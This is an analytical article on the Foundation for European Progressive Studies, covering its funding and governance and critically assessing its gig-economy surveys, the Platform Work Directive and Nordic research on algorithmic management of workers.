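# The Foundation for European Progressive Studies on AI regulation and labour

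## What FEPS is and how it works on digital policy

The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) is a centre-left think tank in Brussels affiliated to the Party of European Socialists (PES), the federation of Europe's national social-democratic, socialist and labour parties. The European Parliament pays for most of its work. For about a decade, FEPS has commissioned research on gig work, software that manages employees and the regulation of artificial intelligence. It is hard to establish whether that research changed centre-left policy, partly because of the kind of organisation FEPS is.

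EU law calls such bodies European political foundations. The European Parliament's *Regulations governing political parties at European level and rules regarding their funding*, an official summary of the 2007 rules, defines one as an affiliate of a European party that "underpins and complements the objectives" of the party. A foundation analyses European policy, runs studies, seminars and training, works with similar bodies to promote democracy, and gives national foundations and academics a place to work together. It must have a legal personality separate from the party's. It may not pursue profit or spend its funding on election or referendum campaigns.

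The idea of a party foundation comes from Germany, where each of the main parties has one (the Social Democrats have the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1524/2007* (2007) let European parties do the same.

Sources differ on whether FEPS was founded in 2007 or 2008. Its legal basis dates from 2007. The European Commission put forward its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) on 27 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 December. UIA's yearbook entry, *Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS)*, also gives December 2007 as the founding date. FEPS could plausibly have been founded on paper that early, since the liberals signed the deed for their own foundation in September 2007, before the rules had passed, according to the European Liberal Forum's *Coordination of Articles of Association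 as of 29 September 2026* (2026).

FEPS gives 2008 as the year of its creation. Its first secretary general took office that year, and EU money could cover a foundation's costs only from 1 September 2008. *Foundation for European Progressive Studies*, from the Authority for European Political Parties and European Political Foundations (APPF), shows that FEPS entered the EU register in 2017. The APPF registers these parties and foundations, checks them and can fine them.

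### Party, group and members

The PES initiated the creation of FEPS. According to FEPS's *Activity Report 2025* (2026), its ex officio members are the PES, the party's women's and youth organisations, the party's group in the Committee of the Regions (the EU's assembly of local and regional politicians), and the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. The S&D group consists of the centre-left members of the European Parliament and is legally separate from both the party and the foundation. The other 72 members are 41 full members, mostly national foundations and think tanks such as the Fondation Jean-Jaurès in France and the Fabian Society in Britain, and 31 observers. FEPS does not direct their work. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it rejects the label of umbrella organisation and describes itself as a platform for those who want to work together at European level.

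The members meet in a general assembly, which elects the president. A smaller bureau steers the foundation and appoints the secretary general, and a scientific council discusses research priorities. FEPS's *2026 Framework Activity Programme* (2025) describes how all three were involved in preparing it. Staff took the priorities for 2026 to the scientific council on 4 April 2025 and to the bureau six days later. The assembly received a draft in June, the bureau made the final decision in September, and the text then went to the European Parliament as the basis of the next grant application. The stated aim of this procedure is to keep the programme "in sync with the agenda" of the party and the S&D group.

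Nicolas Schmit is the president of FEPS. The assembly elected him on 12 December 2025 (FEPS, 2025), and he took over from Maria João Rodrigues on 29 January 2026. Rodrigues, a former Portuguese employment minister, had been president since 2017 and asked to be replaced because she considered her mission accomplished. Schmit was a minister in Luxembourg for 15 years and then EU commissioner for jobs and social rights, and he held that post when the Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive. The secretary general, László Andor, is also a former employment commissioner. He started on 3 June 2019, according to Agence Europe's *László Andor is appointed Secretary-General of Foundation for European Progressive Studies* (2019). Both leaders once ran EU employment policy, which helps explain why the foundation's digital work is so often about labour.

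### Money and independence

In 2025 FEPS received a grant of €5,136,000 from the European Parliament, which made up 92 per cent of its income of €5,562,697. Members paid €215,000, donors gave €63,042, and FEPS drew €122,385 from its reserves. The grant covered almost exactly 95 per cent of FEPS's eligible costs, the most a foundation is allowed. The original rules of 2007 capped the EU share at 85 per cent. Staff cost €2.68 million and meetings about €780,000. Studies and research cost €487,371, roughly half of what FEPS had budgeted for them. Judging by this spending, FEPS brings people together at least as much as it does research.

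FEPS's FAQ describes it as a distinct organisation with its own priorities, "close to, but independent from" the PES. That is a fair description of its legal position, but the two are more closely tied financially. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2025/2445* (2025), which replaced the earlier rules, a foundation applies for EU money through a European party that has at least one member in the Parliament. If FEPS broke with the PES, it would lose its means of applying for the EU money that makes up nine-tenths of its income.

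Public money does protect FEPS from pressure by private donors. No donor may give a foundation more than €18,000 a year, so a technology company could not buy much influence over FEPS's work on technology companies. In a June resolution, *European political parties and foundations* (2026), the European Parliament argued that sustainable funding would "prevent undue private influence". It also asked for a higher cap on donations and for the EU budget to be allowed to cover all of a foundation's eligible costs. MEPs are not neutral on this, since the money goes to foundations tied to their own parties.

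The Authority enforces the limits. Brussels Signal's *EU Socialists fined for 'funding UK Labour Party'* (2025) reported that it fined FEPS €35,960.09 for irregularly putting EU money into the Fabian Society's New Year conference in 2023. The headline names the Labour Party, but the article describes a ruling about the Fabian Society, a think tank affiliated to Labour. FEPS may run joint projects with its members but may not subsidise their own projects, and its *Guided Call for Projects* (2025) states that everything FEPS funds must be a genuine FEPS activity.

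The affiliation probably matters most in FEPS's choice of research subjects. The same call requires anyone proposing a project to state which political process its results are meant to influence. A FEPS survey can still be right, but its sample, its questions and the step from findings to recommendations need the same checking as research from a trade union or an employers' federation.

### The digital work

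Digital policy is a small part of FEPS's work. The foundation's provisional budget for 2025 allocated it 6.6 per cent of activity spending, less than half the share for training. One policy analyst leads the work. Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk, who has a background in law and economics, held the post in March 2023, when FEPS's *Digital programme* (2023) announced a joint research programme with Nordic think tanks and trade unions. According to FEPS, Monty Aal has been the analyst since March 2025. FEPS also lists a project officer, Vanessa Zwisele, on the digital team.

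FEPS has so few staff that it relies on partners for much of its research and part of its audience. It opened the second round of the Nordic programme in November 2025 with the Workers' Group of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other civil society groups. The event brought the programme unusually close to the people who draft the law. Guests included a deputy director-general from the Commission's employment department and Estelle Ceulemans, who coordinates the S&D members on the Parliament's employment committee.

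A recurring term in FEPS's work is *platform work*, which means paid work that people find, or a company organises, through an online platform. Examples include delivering meals, driving passengers and doing small tasks on a computer at home. Early FEPS reports use the term "crowd work" instead. Most of the political argument about platform work concerns employment status, because many platforms treat their workers as self-employed, and self-employed people generally lack employee protections such as a minimum wage or paid leave.

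*Algorithmic management* is the use of software to do what human managers did, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts, monitoring work and rating performance. Platforms depend on it, and so do many ordinary employers. It applies to a courier whose app assigns the next delivery and to a warehouse employee on a permanent contract whose scanner sets the pace. A law on platform work covers only the courier, and that gap explains much of what FEPS has argued since 2023.

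FEPS publishes long research reports, called policy studies, and shorter policy briefs that lead up to recommendations. In 2025 it published 7 studies, 31 briefs, 8 books and 10 essays across all its subjects. It also held 42 events and 38 expert meetings, which were often small gatherings of officials, MEPs and researchers. Some of its digital policy work is practical, such as an October 2026 guide that explains how workers can use EU data protection law to challenge monitoring.

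FEPS also publishes *The Progressive Post*, a magazine founded in 2016 that appears in print three times a year and continuously online. Politicians, academics and activists write for it, and its stated audience is much the same. Several S&D members of the European Parliament wrote for its online opinion page in 2025. Its articles are good evidence of what the centre-left was discussing at the time, but they seldom contain new research.

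A FEPS study presents the views of its authors, who are usually outside academics or staff of partner organisations. FEPS chooses the subject, pays some or all of the cost and publishes the result, but this does not mean it endorses every recommendation. Better sources for the foundation's own position are the statements it issues in its own name, such as the "FEPS Reacts" series on new Commission plans, and letters from its president. In its newsletter of 8 June, for example, FEPS (2026) told progressives to stop treating AI regulation as a burden and start using it as a tool. News reports tend to attribute an author's findings to FEPS itself.

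### How an EU law is made

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each decide what changes they want. Their negotiators then agree on a common text, which both institutions must adopt. The new rules on political foundations show how long this can take. The Commission proposed them on 25 November 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). EUbusiness' *EU deal on new rules for European political parties* describes the provisional deal, which the negotiators reached only in 2025. The Parliament approved the text that October by 446 votes to 162, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves reform of European political parties and their foundations*, and the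 Council followed in November. Those rules are a regulation, like the AI Act, so they apply directly in every member state. The rules on platform work are a directive, which sets a result that each government must achieve through its own national law by a deadline.

### What would count as influence

A think tank can try to be heard at any of these stages, from the months before the Commission drafts a proposal to national parliaments' debates over a directive, but it is harder to show that it succeeded. FEPS's annual report counts publications, events, followers and appearances in at least 61 media outlets, all of which measure activity or reach. Two of the outlets it names, Politico and Euractiv, are also on its list of commercial partners.

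A citation in an official text is usually the best available evidence of FEPS's influence. If a Commission impact assessment or a Parliament report cites a FEPS survey, someone close to the law knew about it. But officials also cite studies to justify decisions they have already made, so a figure that supports part of the argument is stronger evidence than a title in a long footnote.

Wording shared by a FEPS paper and a later S&D amendment can be good evidence of influence if it is distinctive. The claim that technology should serve people shows little, because people across the centre-left make it. An unusual definition or a specific legal device is better evidence, though it may have come from a trade union in both cases, since the same few dozen people attend the same meetings. The evidence is stronger if nobody else used the wording before FEPS did.

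The movement of people between these bodies is evidence that FEPS has plenty of access. The secretaries general of the PES, the S&D group and the European Trade Union Confederation all spoke at the handover from Rodrigues to Schmit, FEPS (2026) reported. But Schmit came to FEPS after he had left the Commission, so his presidency cannot explain anything the Commission proposed while he was there. FEPS also offers policy advice to centre-left politicians in office and in opposition, and these records would not show whether a private briefing had changed a minister's mind.

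Timing is the last and weakest of the four. FEPS plans its programme around the agenda of the party and the S&D group, and it selects projects with a political process already in mind. Its studies would tend to appear shortly before the relevant laws even if nobody in the Parliament read them, so a study's publication a few months before a law is little evidence that it influenced the law.

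## The gig economy surveys and the Platform Work Directive

When FEPS began studying platform work in January 2016, nobody knew how many Europeans did it. Official labour statistics had no category for it, and most researchers had studied particular platforms. FEPS and UNI Europa, the European federation of service workers' unions, asked the University of Hertfordshire to survey whole populations instead. Ursula Huws, a professor of labour and globalisation, led the work with the statistician Neil Spencer, and the polling company Ipsos MORI did the interviews.

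National partners paid part of the cost. Many were trade unions, such as IG Metall and ver.di in Germany, and others were research institutes or centre-left foundations. In Estonia the national parliament contributed. The unions had an interest in showing that gig work was widespread and growing, so the method deserves close scrutiny, although some results were awkward for them.

### What the surveys asked and found

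The first surveys were extra questions in Ipsos MORI's online omnibus, a regular poll on many unrelated subjects, so people did not take part out of an interest in gig work. Around 2,000 people answered in each country. The analysts weighted the answers to match the population by characteristics such as age, gender and region.

Huws counted British respondents if they had ever done paid work in any of three ways: from home through a website such as Upwork or Clickworker, for different customers outside the home through a site such as Handy or Taskrabbit, or by driving someone for a fee through an app such as Uber or BlaBlaCar. Other countries' questionnaires named local sites. Huws did not ask people whether they were "crowd workers", a term few would have understood. The criteria were broad enough to include drivers on BlaBlaCar, which is mainly a car-pooling service for sharing the cost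 of petrol, and a builder who had once found a customer online.

*Crowd Work in Europe* (Huws, Spencer and Joyce, 2016) reported the results for the first five countries. *Work in the European Gig Economy* (Huws, Spencer and colleagues, 2017) added Switzerland and Italy. By May 2019 the team had carried out 14 online surveys in 13 countries, with a total of 29,436 interviews. Huws, Spencer and Coates summarised the results in *The Platformisation of Work in Europe*.

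| Country and year | People interviewed | Ever did platform work | Did it at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2016 | 2,238 | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Sweden, 2016 | 2,146 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Netherlands, 2016 | 2,125 | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| Germany, 2016 | 2,180 | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| Austria, 2016 | 1,969 | 18.9% | 9.5% |
| Switzerland, 2017 | 2,001 | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Italy, 2017 | 2,199 | 21.7% | 12.4% |
| Estonia, 2018 | 2,000 | 19.6% | 8.1% |
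| Finland, 2018 | 2,000 | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Spain, 2018 | 2,182 | 27.5% | 17.0% |
| Slovenia, 2019 | 2,001 | 36.2% | 18.5% |
| Czechia, 2019 | 2,000 | 44.1% | 28.5% |
| UK, 2019 | 2,235 | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| France, 2019 | 2,159 | 15.4% | 7.7% |

Platform work was much more common in some countries than in others. Rates were highest in Czechia, Slovenia and Spain and lowest in richer northern countries, so Huws and her colleagues thought low wages were the most likely explanation. Austria and Switzerland do not fit that pattern, and the researchers could only suggest that seasonal work in tourism and farming might be the reason.

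### The British figures in full

The British survey of January 2016 covered people aged 16 to 75. Of these, 9.3 per cent had done platform work at some time, which would be roughly 4.5 million people. Some 5.7 per cent did it at least monthly, and 4.7 per cent, or 2.26 million people, did it at least weekly.

The number is smaller still if only people who relied on platforms for most of their income are counted. About a third of the platform workers who answered the question said that platforms provided more than half of their personal income, equivalent to 2.7 per cent of adults, or 1.33 million people. Huws and colleagues also counted a "core" group who earned most of their income this way, worked at least weekly and used an app that notified them when work was available. This group was 1.5 per cent of adults, or 720,000 people. The survey's figures therefore range from 720,000 to 4.5 million,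 depending on who is counted.

The smaller estimates are based on very few people. In the table that compares income with frequency, only 55 British respondents earned most of their income from platforms, and 15 of them did such work less than once a week. That is possible for a translator with one big job a month, or for a student with hardly any other income. But in Sweden, 36 per cent of the occasional workers said platforms provided most of their income, compared with 38 per cent of the weekly workers. I find the figure for occasional workers hard to believe, and some respondents may have misread the questions or clicked through them carelessly.

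### How far to trust the numbers

Careless answers matter a great deal when a survey measures something rare. If three people in a hundred tick "yes" to everything, they add about three percentage points to the result, which would be more than half of the British weekly figure for 2016. Online panels carry a further risk because their members spend time online and often receive small rewards for filling in questionnaires, which is similar to click work.

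Some of the answers look careless. On average, platform workers said they had done between four and six of the eight types of work on the list. Women made up 49 per cent of the would-be drivers in the British survey, but only 3 per cent of Britain's self-employed taxi drivers. The authors suggested that people were desperate enough to offer to do anything, but careless answers would have produced the same pattern.

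In spring 2017 the team tested its method by having Ipsos MORI put some of the same questions to 1,794 people in Britain face to face and to 1,205 people in Switzerland by telephone.

| Survey | Ever did platform work | Did it at least weekly |
|---|---|---|
| UK, online | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| UK, face to face | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Switzerland, online | 18.2% | 10.0% |
| Switzerland, telephone | 6.8% | 4.4% |

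The authors argued that a sample with many heavy internet users should exaggerate frequent work most, and in Britain the weekly figures from the online survey and the face-to-face interviews almost matched. This is reassuring, but the interviews took place 14 months after the online survey. If weekly platform work was growing steadily towards the 9.6 per cent of 2019, it should have reached about 6.5 per cent by then. The interviewers found 4.9 per cent, so the online method may have overstated the British figure somewhat.

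The Swiss surveys took place within weeks of each other, but the telephone figure was less than half the online one. In the full version of *The Platformisation of Work in Europe*, Huws, Spencer and colleagues attributed the gap to the telephone method, since interviewers had to read out long lists of options and people may disclose less when speaking to a stranger. They cited a German pilot in which a telephone survey found implausibly little undeclared work. That may explain part of the gap. But the team published the online figures without adjustment, and the 2019 summary describes the offline results as having "broadly" replicated them, which overstates how closely the Swiss figures matched.

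Most other surveys produced lower numbers. The OECD cites a British online survey by the CIPD, a body for human resources professionals, in which 4 per cent of adults had done platform work in the previous 12 months. Huws's team found that a higher share did it every week.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a survey called COLLEEM in 2017 and 2018. Its second round estimated that about 11 per cent of people had ever done platform work and that it was the main job for 1.4 per cent. COLLEEM used commercial online panels, and the OECD warns that their members may do more online work than other people.

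The European Trade Union Institute, the research body of the European unions, surveyed people by telephone. Zwysen (2022), in *Internet and platform work survey*, estimated that 5.6 per cent of working-age people in the EU, or 15.6 million, were platform workers in 2021. For 1.6 per cent, it was the main activity, meaning that it provided at least half their income or took up at least 20 hours a week. The institute had no motive to understate platform work, although a telephone survey may undercount it. Its estimate is far below the 43 million that Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, took from the Council's website. That figure originated as a 2021 forecast for 2025.

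The FEPS surveys are therefore weak evidence of how many platform workers a country has, but better evidence of growth in Britain, where the team used the same kind of online survey twice. Full Fact accepted the doubling in *Has the gig economy doubled in size in three years?* (2019), though it could not yet confirm that the survey's wording had stayed the same.

Full Fact also rejected the claim, made in FEPS's *UK's gig economy workforce has doubled since 2016* (2019), that British workers were increasingly likely to earn a living from several sources. Nobody had asked the new platform workers how many sources of income they had before. Official figures showed about 1.1 million people with a second job, almost the same as three years earlier. The survey implied 4.7 million weekly platform workers, most of them with other income. Both figures can be right only if a lot of platform work is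 too small or irregular for people to report as a job.

### What Huws concluded

Huws saw platform work as the most visible part of two wider changes: people were piecing together incomes from several sources, and employers were managing ordinary staff through software. She did not think platform workers were a separate class. In most countries more than nine in ten had other income, and weekly platform workers were no more likely than other people to call themselves self-employed.

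The second change is clear in the surveys. The share of British adults who used an app or website to learn of new tasks or to log their work rose from 15.8 per cent in 2016 to 27.2 per cent in 2019. In Sweden, about 20 per cent of adults used such tools without doing any platform work, roughly three times the share who used them and did platform work. The survey questions were imprecise, and an app for logging hours is very different from an algorithm that fires people. Still, the basic point does not depend on the exact number of platform workers.

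Huws and colleagues therefore concluded that it was "neither possible nor useful" to isolate platform workers and regulate them separately. FEPS's secretary general and his counterpart at UNI Europa endorsed that view in the foreword, but the EU later adopted a law specifically for platform workers, the Platform Work Directive.

### From proposal to law

Schmit, then a commissioner, proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021. The Commission expected it to give employee status to between 1.7 and 4.1 million people whom platforms were wrongly treating as self-employed. The draft listed five signs of control, such as setting pay or supervising work electronically. If two were present, the law would presume the worker was an employee.

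Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian member of the S&D group, negotiated for the Parliament. In February 2023, MEPs approved a position that dropped the two-out-of-five test, so that the presumption would apply more widely and the platform would have to disprove it. That June, the governments asked for a harder test that required three signs out of seven.

Negotiators agreed on a threshold of two out of five criteria in December 2023, but too few governments would accept the deal. A second deal, in February 2024, removed the common list and left the details to national law. Even then, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support. Four governments can block a law of this kind if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these four represented slightly more than that.

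Greece and Estonia dropped their objections to the Platform Work Directive on 11 March 2024. The Parliament approved it in April by 554 votes to 56, and the Council adopted it on 14 October. Only Germany abstained, because its coalition was split, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

### How the presumption of employment works

Under the directive, a courier whose contract describes her as self-employed can challenge that description, as can her representatives or a public authority. They start with facts indicating that the platform directs and controls her work. For example, the app might set her pay, track her route and give her fewer orders when she refuses one. National law, collective agreements and the case law of the EU's Court of Justice determine which facts count.

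Once those facts are established, the law presumes an employment relationship. The platform then has the burden of proving that she is self-employed. If it fails, she gets the rights of an employee under national law.

The directive did not automatically make anyone an employee. Somebody has to bring a case or start an inspection, and the platform can still win. Governments do not have to apply the presumption of employment in tax, criminal or social security proceedings. I think the biggest weakness is the lack of a common list of criteria, because couriers who use the same app in the same way could have a different status in different countries.

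### The rules on algorithmic management

Most of the chapter on algorithmic management also covers the genuinely self-employed, so it matters even to people who lose that argument. A platform must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what those systems take into account. It may not process data about their emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are not working or offering to work, or try to predict whether they will join a union.

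The strictest rules concern losing work. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation. Platforms must also assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. FEPS later wanted similar protection for all employees.

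### The objections

Platforms argued that people choose this work because they can log on when they like, and that employee status would bring fixed shifts and fewer jobs. Supporters of the directive replied that no EU law requires employers to set fixed shifts, and that a platform that really leaves people free can rebut the presumption of employment.

The Hertfordshire interviews support both sides to some extent. Workers generally valued the flexibility. But one London driver, referred to as Serkan, had started driving for extra cash and found that he needed £800 a month in fares to cover his car loan and petrol. Earning that took up nearly all his free time. He was one of only 15 interviewees, six of whom the team had found through trade unions, so the interviews don't show how common his situation is.

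France, one of the sceptical governments, had set up negotiations between platforms and representatives of self-employed drivers and couriers, and it did not want an EU presumption to override them. The final text addressed this objection by leaving the test to national law, but this gave up the uniformity that Schmit had wanted.

Critics can also draw an argument from FEPS's own surveys. If most platform workers already have another job, employee status may matter less to them than the campaign suggested. Huws answered that labour law already covers second jobs and should treat those on platforms no differently. That is right in principle, but a government can't use it to estimate how many people the presumption would help.

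### What FEPS contributed

In their 2017 report, Huws and colleagues anticipated a central feature of the directive by proposing that anyone who failed a test of genuine self-employment should count as a subordinate worker by default, with the burden of proof on the employer. They also wanted workers to receive reasons for dismissal and to be able to challenge bad customer ratings.

This is suggestive, but the International Labour Organization had already recommended a legal presumption of employment in 2006. Huws's test was whether workers set their own prices, decide how to do the job, can hire others, can work for several clients and keep the intellectual property in what they produce. The Commission's five signs included much of this, but so had the work of labour lawyers for decades. The Commission's list left out intellectual property, the one unusual item in Huws's test.

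FEPS's public demands were less specific. When it announced the British results in July 2019, its digital policy adviser, Justin Nogarede, called for platform workers to have access to social protection and did not mention a presumption of employment. FEPS published a study of platform workers' employment terms in January 2024, after governments had rejected one deal, so the study could have affected only the last round of talks.

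The Commission's headline figure of 28 million platform workers in 2021 came from a study it had commissioned, not from FEPS. It is unconfirmed whether the EU's official documents cite the Huws surveys.

### The deadline of 2 December 2026

Governments had two years to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The tags on Haász's (2026) article, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, list Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Estonia had helped to block the directive in early 2024. Just before the deadline, about half of the countries without a law were at least debating one, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

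The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that on the day itself the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Governments that act late risk fines. Unions also worried that some governments would use the new law to weaken existing protections.

Germany had no draft bill a month before the deadline. The dispute there has moved on to subcontractors, which some delivery platforms use to supply their riders. These riders may already be employees, but of a small firm rather than the platform. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supported a ban on subcontracted labour in the sector.

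## Software as manager: the Nordic studies and the case for a new EU law

FEPS wants an EU law on algorithmic management that covers ordinary employees as well as platform workers. Its main evidence is a survey of trade union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard published in *Computer in Command* in June 2024. Jensen and Nørgaard work for Cevea, a centre-left think tank in Copenhagen, and Oosterwijk was FEPS's digital policy analyst at the time.

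Most earlier research consisted of case studies, usually of platform companies. Case studies can show how software changes a job, but not how often this happens or whether affected workers are worse off on average.

### Who answered

Five unions sent the questionnaire to their members: Handels in Sweden, PAM in Finland, HK in Norway, and 3F and a separate HK in Denmark. The researchers concentrated on warehouses and customer service, including telemarketing, because they expected algorithmic management to be common there. The sample turned out more mixed, partly because the Norwegian union had poor records of its members' occupations and wrote to a cross-section of all of them, which brought in people from shops, offices, aviation and finance. The Danish sample also included public employees who serve citizens. The Swedish sample had no customer service staff because their union did not want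 to take part. About half of the respondents in the analysis worked in warehouses or customer service.

The survey drew 6,769 responses, 5,141 of them complete. The response rate was 15.3 per cent. Only 5 per cent of members aged 30 or under completed the survey, compared with 17 per cent of those aged 51 to 60. Weighting by age and gender made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for motivation. Members who resented being monitored may have been keener to answer their union's questions about it.

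### Eight kinds of software management

The researchers avoided the term "algorithmic management" and asked about eight specific practices. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were sure, or thought, that a computer system did each of these things at their workplace.

| Practice | All respondents | Warehouses | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocates tasks | 34% | 44% | 33% |
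| Schedules shifts | 28% | 31% | 32% |
| Tracks working time and breaks | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| Tracks location | 27% | 26% | not asked |
| Monitors computer activity | 42% | not asked | 41% |
| Monitors speed | 42% | 61% | 58% |
| Evaluates quality of work | 40% | 50% | 52% |
| Ranks staff on a leaderboard | 15% | 14% | 30% |

About 76 per cent reported at least one of the eight practices. That figure covers the whole sample, including office staff, although *Computer in command* (2024), FEPS's web summary of the study, attributes it to workers in "sectors like warehousing and telemarketing". The study's policy chapter also uses the figure to argue that these practices are "quickly becoming mainstream", but a single survey of sectors chosen for their heavy use of such software can't show that.

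The software rarely replaced the manager completely. Among people whose tasks it helped allocate, 20 per cent thought the computer decided alone, compared with 10 per cent for shifts. Many respondents were guessing, and 73 per cent of those asked about monitoring of their computer activity were unsure or did not know, although EU data protection law requires employers to tell staff what data they collect.

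Among people whose speed or quality was measured by a computer, some 31 per cent believed the results could lead to warnings, 22 per cent to dismissals or lay-offs, and 30 per cent to a pay rise or bonus.

To compare workers, Jensen and colleagues combined the answers into an index. Each person answered seven of the eight questions, because the one about location and the one about computer activity went to different groups. "Yes, definitely" counted as 3 points, "yes, I think so" as 2, "no, I don't think so" as 1 and "no, definitely not" as 0. The researchers averaged the points and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. Someone with three definite yeses, one probable yes and three definite noes would score 11 out of 21, or 0.52.

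This method counts doubt as partial exposure. A person who answered "no, I don't think so" seven times would score 0.33, not far below the sample average of 0.38. The researchers got much the same results when they counted certain and uncertain answers alike, so the correlations probably hold, but the average score is harder to interpret.

### What went with more software

The researchers then used regression to estimate how outcomes change with exposure, holding constant gender, age, pay, education, country, sector, workplace size and whether the person had a managerial role. The table gives the predicted scores, from 0 to 1, for a typical respondent, a Danish man in his forties with vocational training who works in a warehouse.

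| Outcome | No exposure | Maximum exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Trust between staff and management | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Job satisfaction and motivation | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Workload | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Stress | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fear of losing the job | 0.14 | 0.33 |

All six differences are statistically significant and in the same direction. A rise of 0.23 in stress is almost one step on a five-point answer scale. But the table compares the two ends of the exposure index, and only 8 per cent of respondents scored 0 and 3 per cent scored 1. If two workers' exposure differs by a quarter of the scale, the expected difference in their stress is about 0.06.

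Stress rose by about two-thirds, though a journal editorial in 2026 said it "nearly doubled". Even the two-thirds figure means little, because the stress scale is built from answer options. Exposure and all the controls together account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in stress between workers.

### Where workers have a say

The part of the study most useful for policy concerns employee influence. Respondents said how much influence they and their colleagues had on company decisions, and how much the company consulted them before it introduced new computer systems. Jensen and colleagues then estimated the effect of maximum exposure separately for people with no influence and people with full influence.

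| Outcome | Change with no influence | Change with full influence |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −0.25 | +0.06 |
| Trust | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Satisfaction and motivation | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Workload | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Stress | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Fear of losing the job | +0.15 | +0.19 |

The first three harms disappear when influence is high. The small positive estimates are not distinguishable from zero, so the policy chapter's suggestion that influence can "even reverse" the damage goes too far. Very few people reported such high influence, and the median score was 0.25. By the study's coefficients, a worker halfway up the influence scale would still lose about 0.09 in autonomy at maximum exposure, and the loss would reach zero only at a score of about 0.8.

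Clear communication from management helped with the same three outcomes but did not completely remove the loss of autonomy or trust. The question was about management decisions in general and did not mention software. It may therefore have identified well-run companies, where people would be more content whatever systems they used.

For workload, stress and job insecurity, the researchers found no statistically significant benefit from influence. From this they concluded that consultation is not enough and that the law must set limits, so the finding is central to FEPS's case. But it is weaker than it looks, because the estimated effects on stress and workload both fall by almost half when influence is high. The margin of error on the stress estimate is wide enough that full influence might remove nearly all of the extra stress or none of it. The researchers acknowledge this uncertainty in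 the results chapter but write their recommendations as if the question were settled.

### Does the software cause the harm?

Jensen and colleagues describe their study as "merely correlational". Nobody assigned the software at random, so companies that use a lot of it may differ in other ways. A warehouse with tight margins might buy monitoring software and also employ too few people, which would stress its staff even without the software. Stressed or distrustful workers may also be more likely to notice that they are being watched. The controls for sector and pay only partly address these problems. Even so, the authors write of "consequences" from the title onwards and claim "strong evidence" for them in the conclusion.

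Workers' judgements were more divided. Among those who reported at least one of the practices, 34 per cent agreed that the software reduced their freedom to decide how to work and 34 per cent disagreed. Thirty-eight per cent said it increased their stress and 35 per cent said it did not. Only 23 per cent thought it reduced their motivation, half the share who disagreed.

The quarter of respondents with the highest exposure gave much more negative answers. Of these, 58 per cent said the software made their day busier and 56 per cent said it made them more stressed, while fewer than one in five disagreed with either statement. This supports the idea that the amount of monitoring matters and suggests that a single system for planning shifts may do little harm.

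A representative survey of German and Spanish workers, by Fernández-Macías and colleagues in 2023, found weak and mixed links between algorithmic management and working conditions. Jensen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exposed workers, since only 7 per cent of the Germans had experienced more than one form of algorithmic management. The explanation is reasonable and a good reason to study warehouses, but it also means the Nordic figures are weak evidence about the average European employee.

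The authors argue that the harms are probably at least as large in other countries, because Nordic workers have unusually strong rights. This makes sense for autonomy and trust, which workers' influence seems to protect, but less so for stress. If that influence does not reduce stress, as the study concludes, weaker unions elsewhere are no reason to expect more stress there.

More recent research by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, is consistent with the Nordic survey. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) report in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that this research links algorithmic performance monitoring to greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The similar findings make coincidence less likely, but they do not show that monitoring causes these problems. A causal effect is plausible, especially for heavily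 monitored workers, but its size is unknown.

### The other studies

FEPS published a study of worker representation in the digital workplace in 2021, before the Nordic programme began. The programme's first report on management software, *Algorithms by and for the workers*, followed in January 2024. Juego, Østbø Kuldova and Oosterwijk drew on early findings from company case studies and argued for co-determination, in which workers share in decisions about new technology. They made this recommendation five months before the survey results that FEPS now cites in support of it.

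Glavind and Oosterwijk's report on platform workers, from the same month, used Danish administrative data. They found a marked rise in the number of people paid by fee rather than salary in transport and in information and communication. Most of these people were young and non-Danish, with little education. The data avoid the careless answers that are a problem in online surveys, but a fee-paid worker does not necessarily work for a platform.

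The survey also led to separate country reports. Finland had the highest exposure in customer service, with an average index score of 0.66, compared with 0.37 in Denmark. Fewer than half of the Finnish respondents were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt they could influence how it used algorithms. In October 2024 FEPS added case studies from seven sectors in the Nordic countries. These can show how managers use a system in practice, but not how common the effects are.

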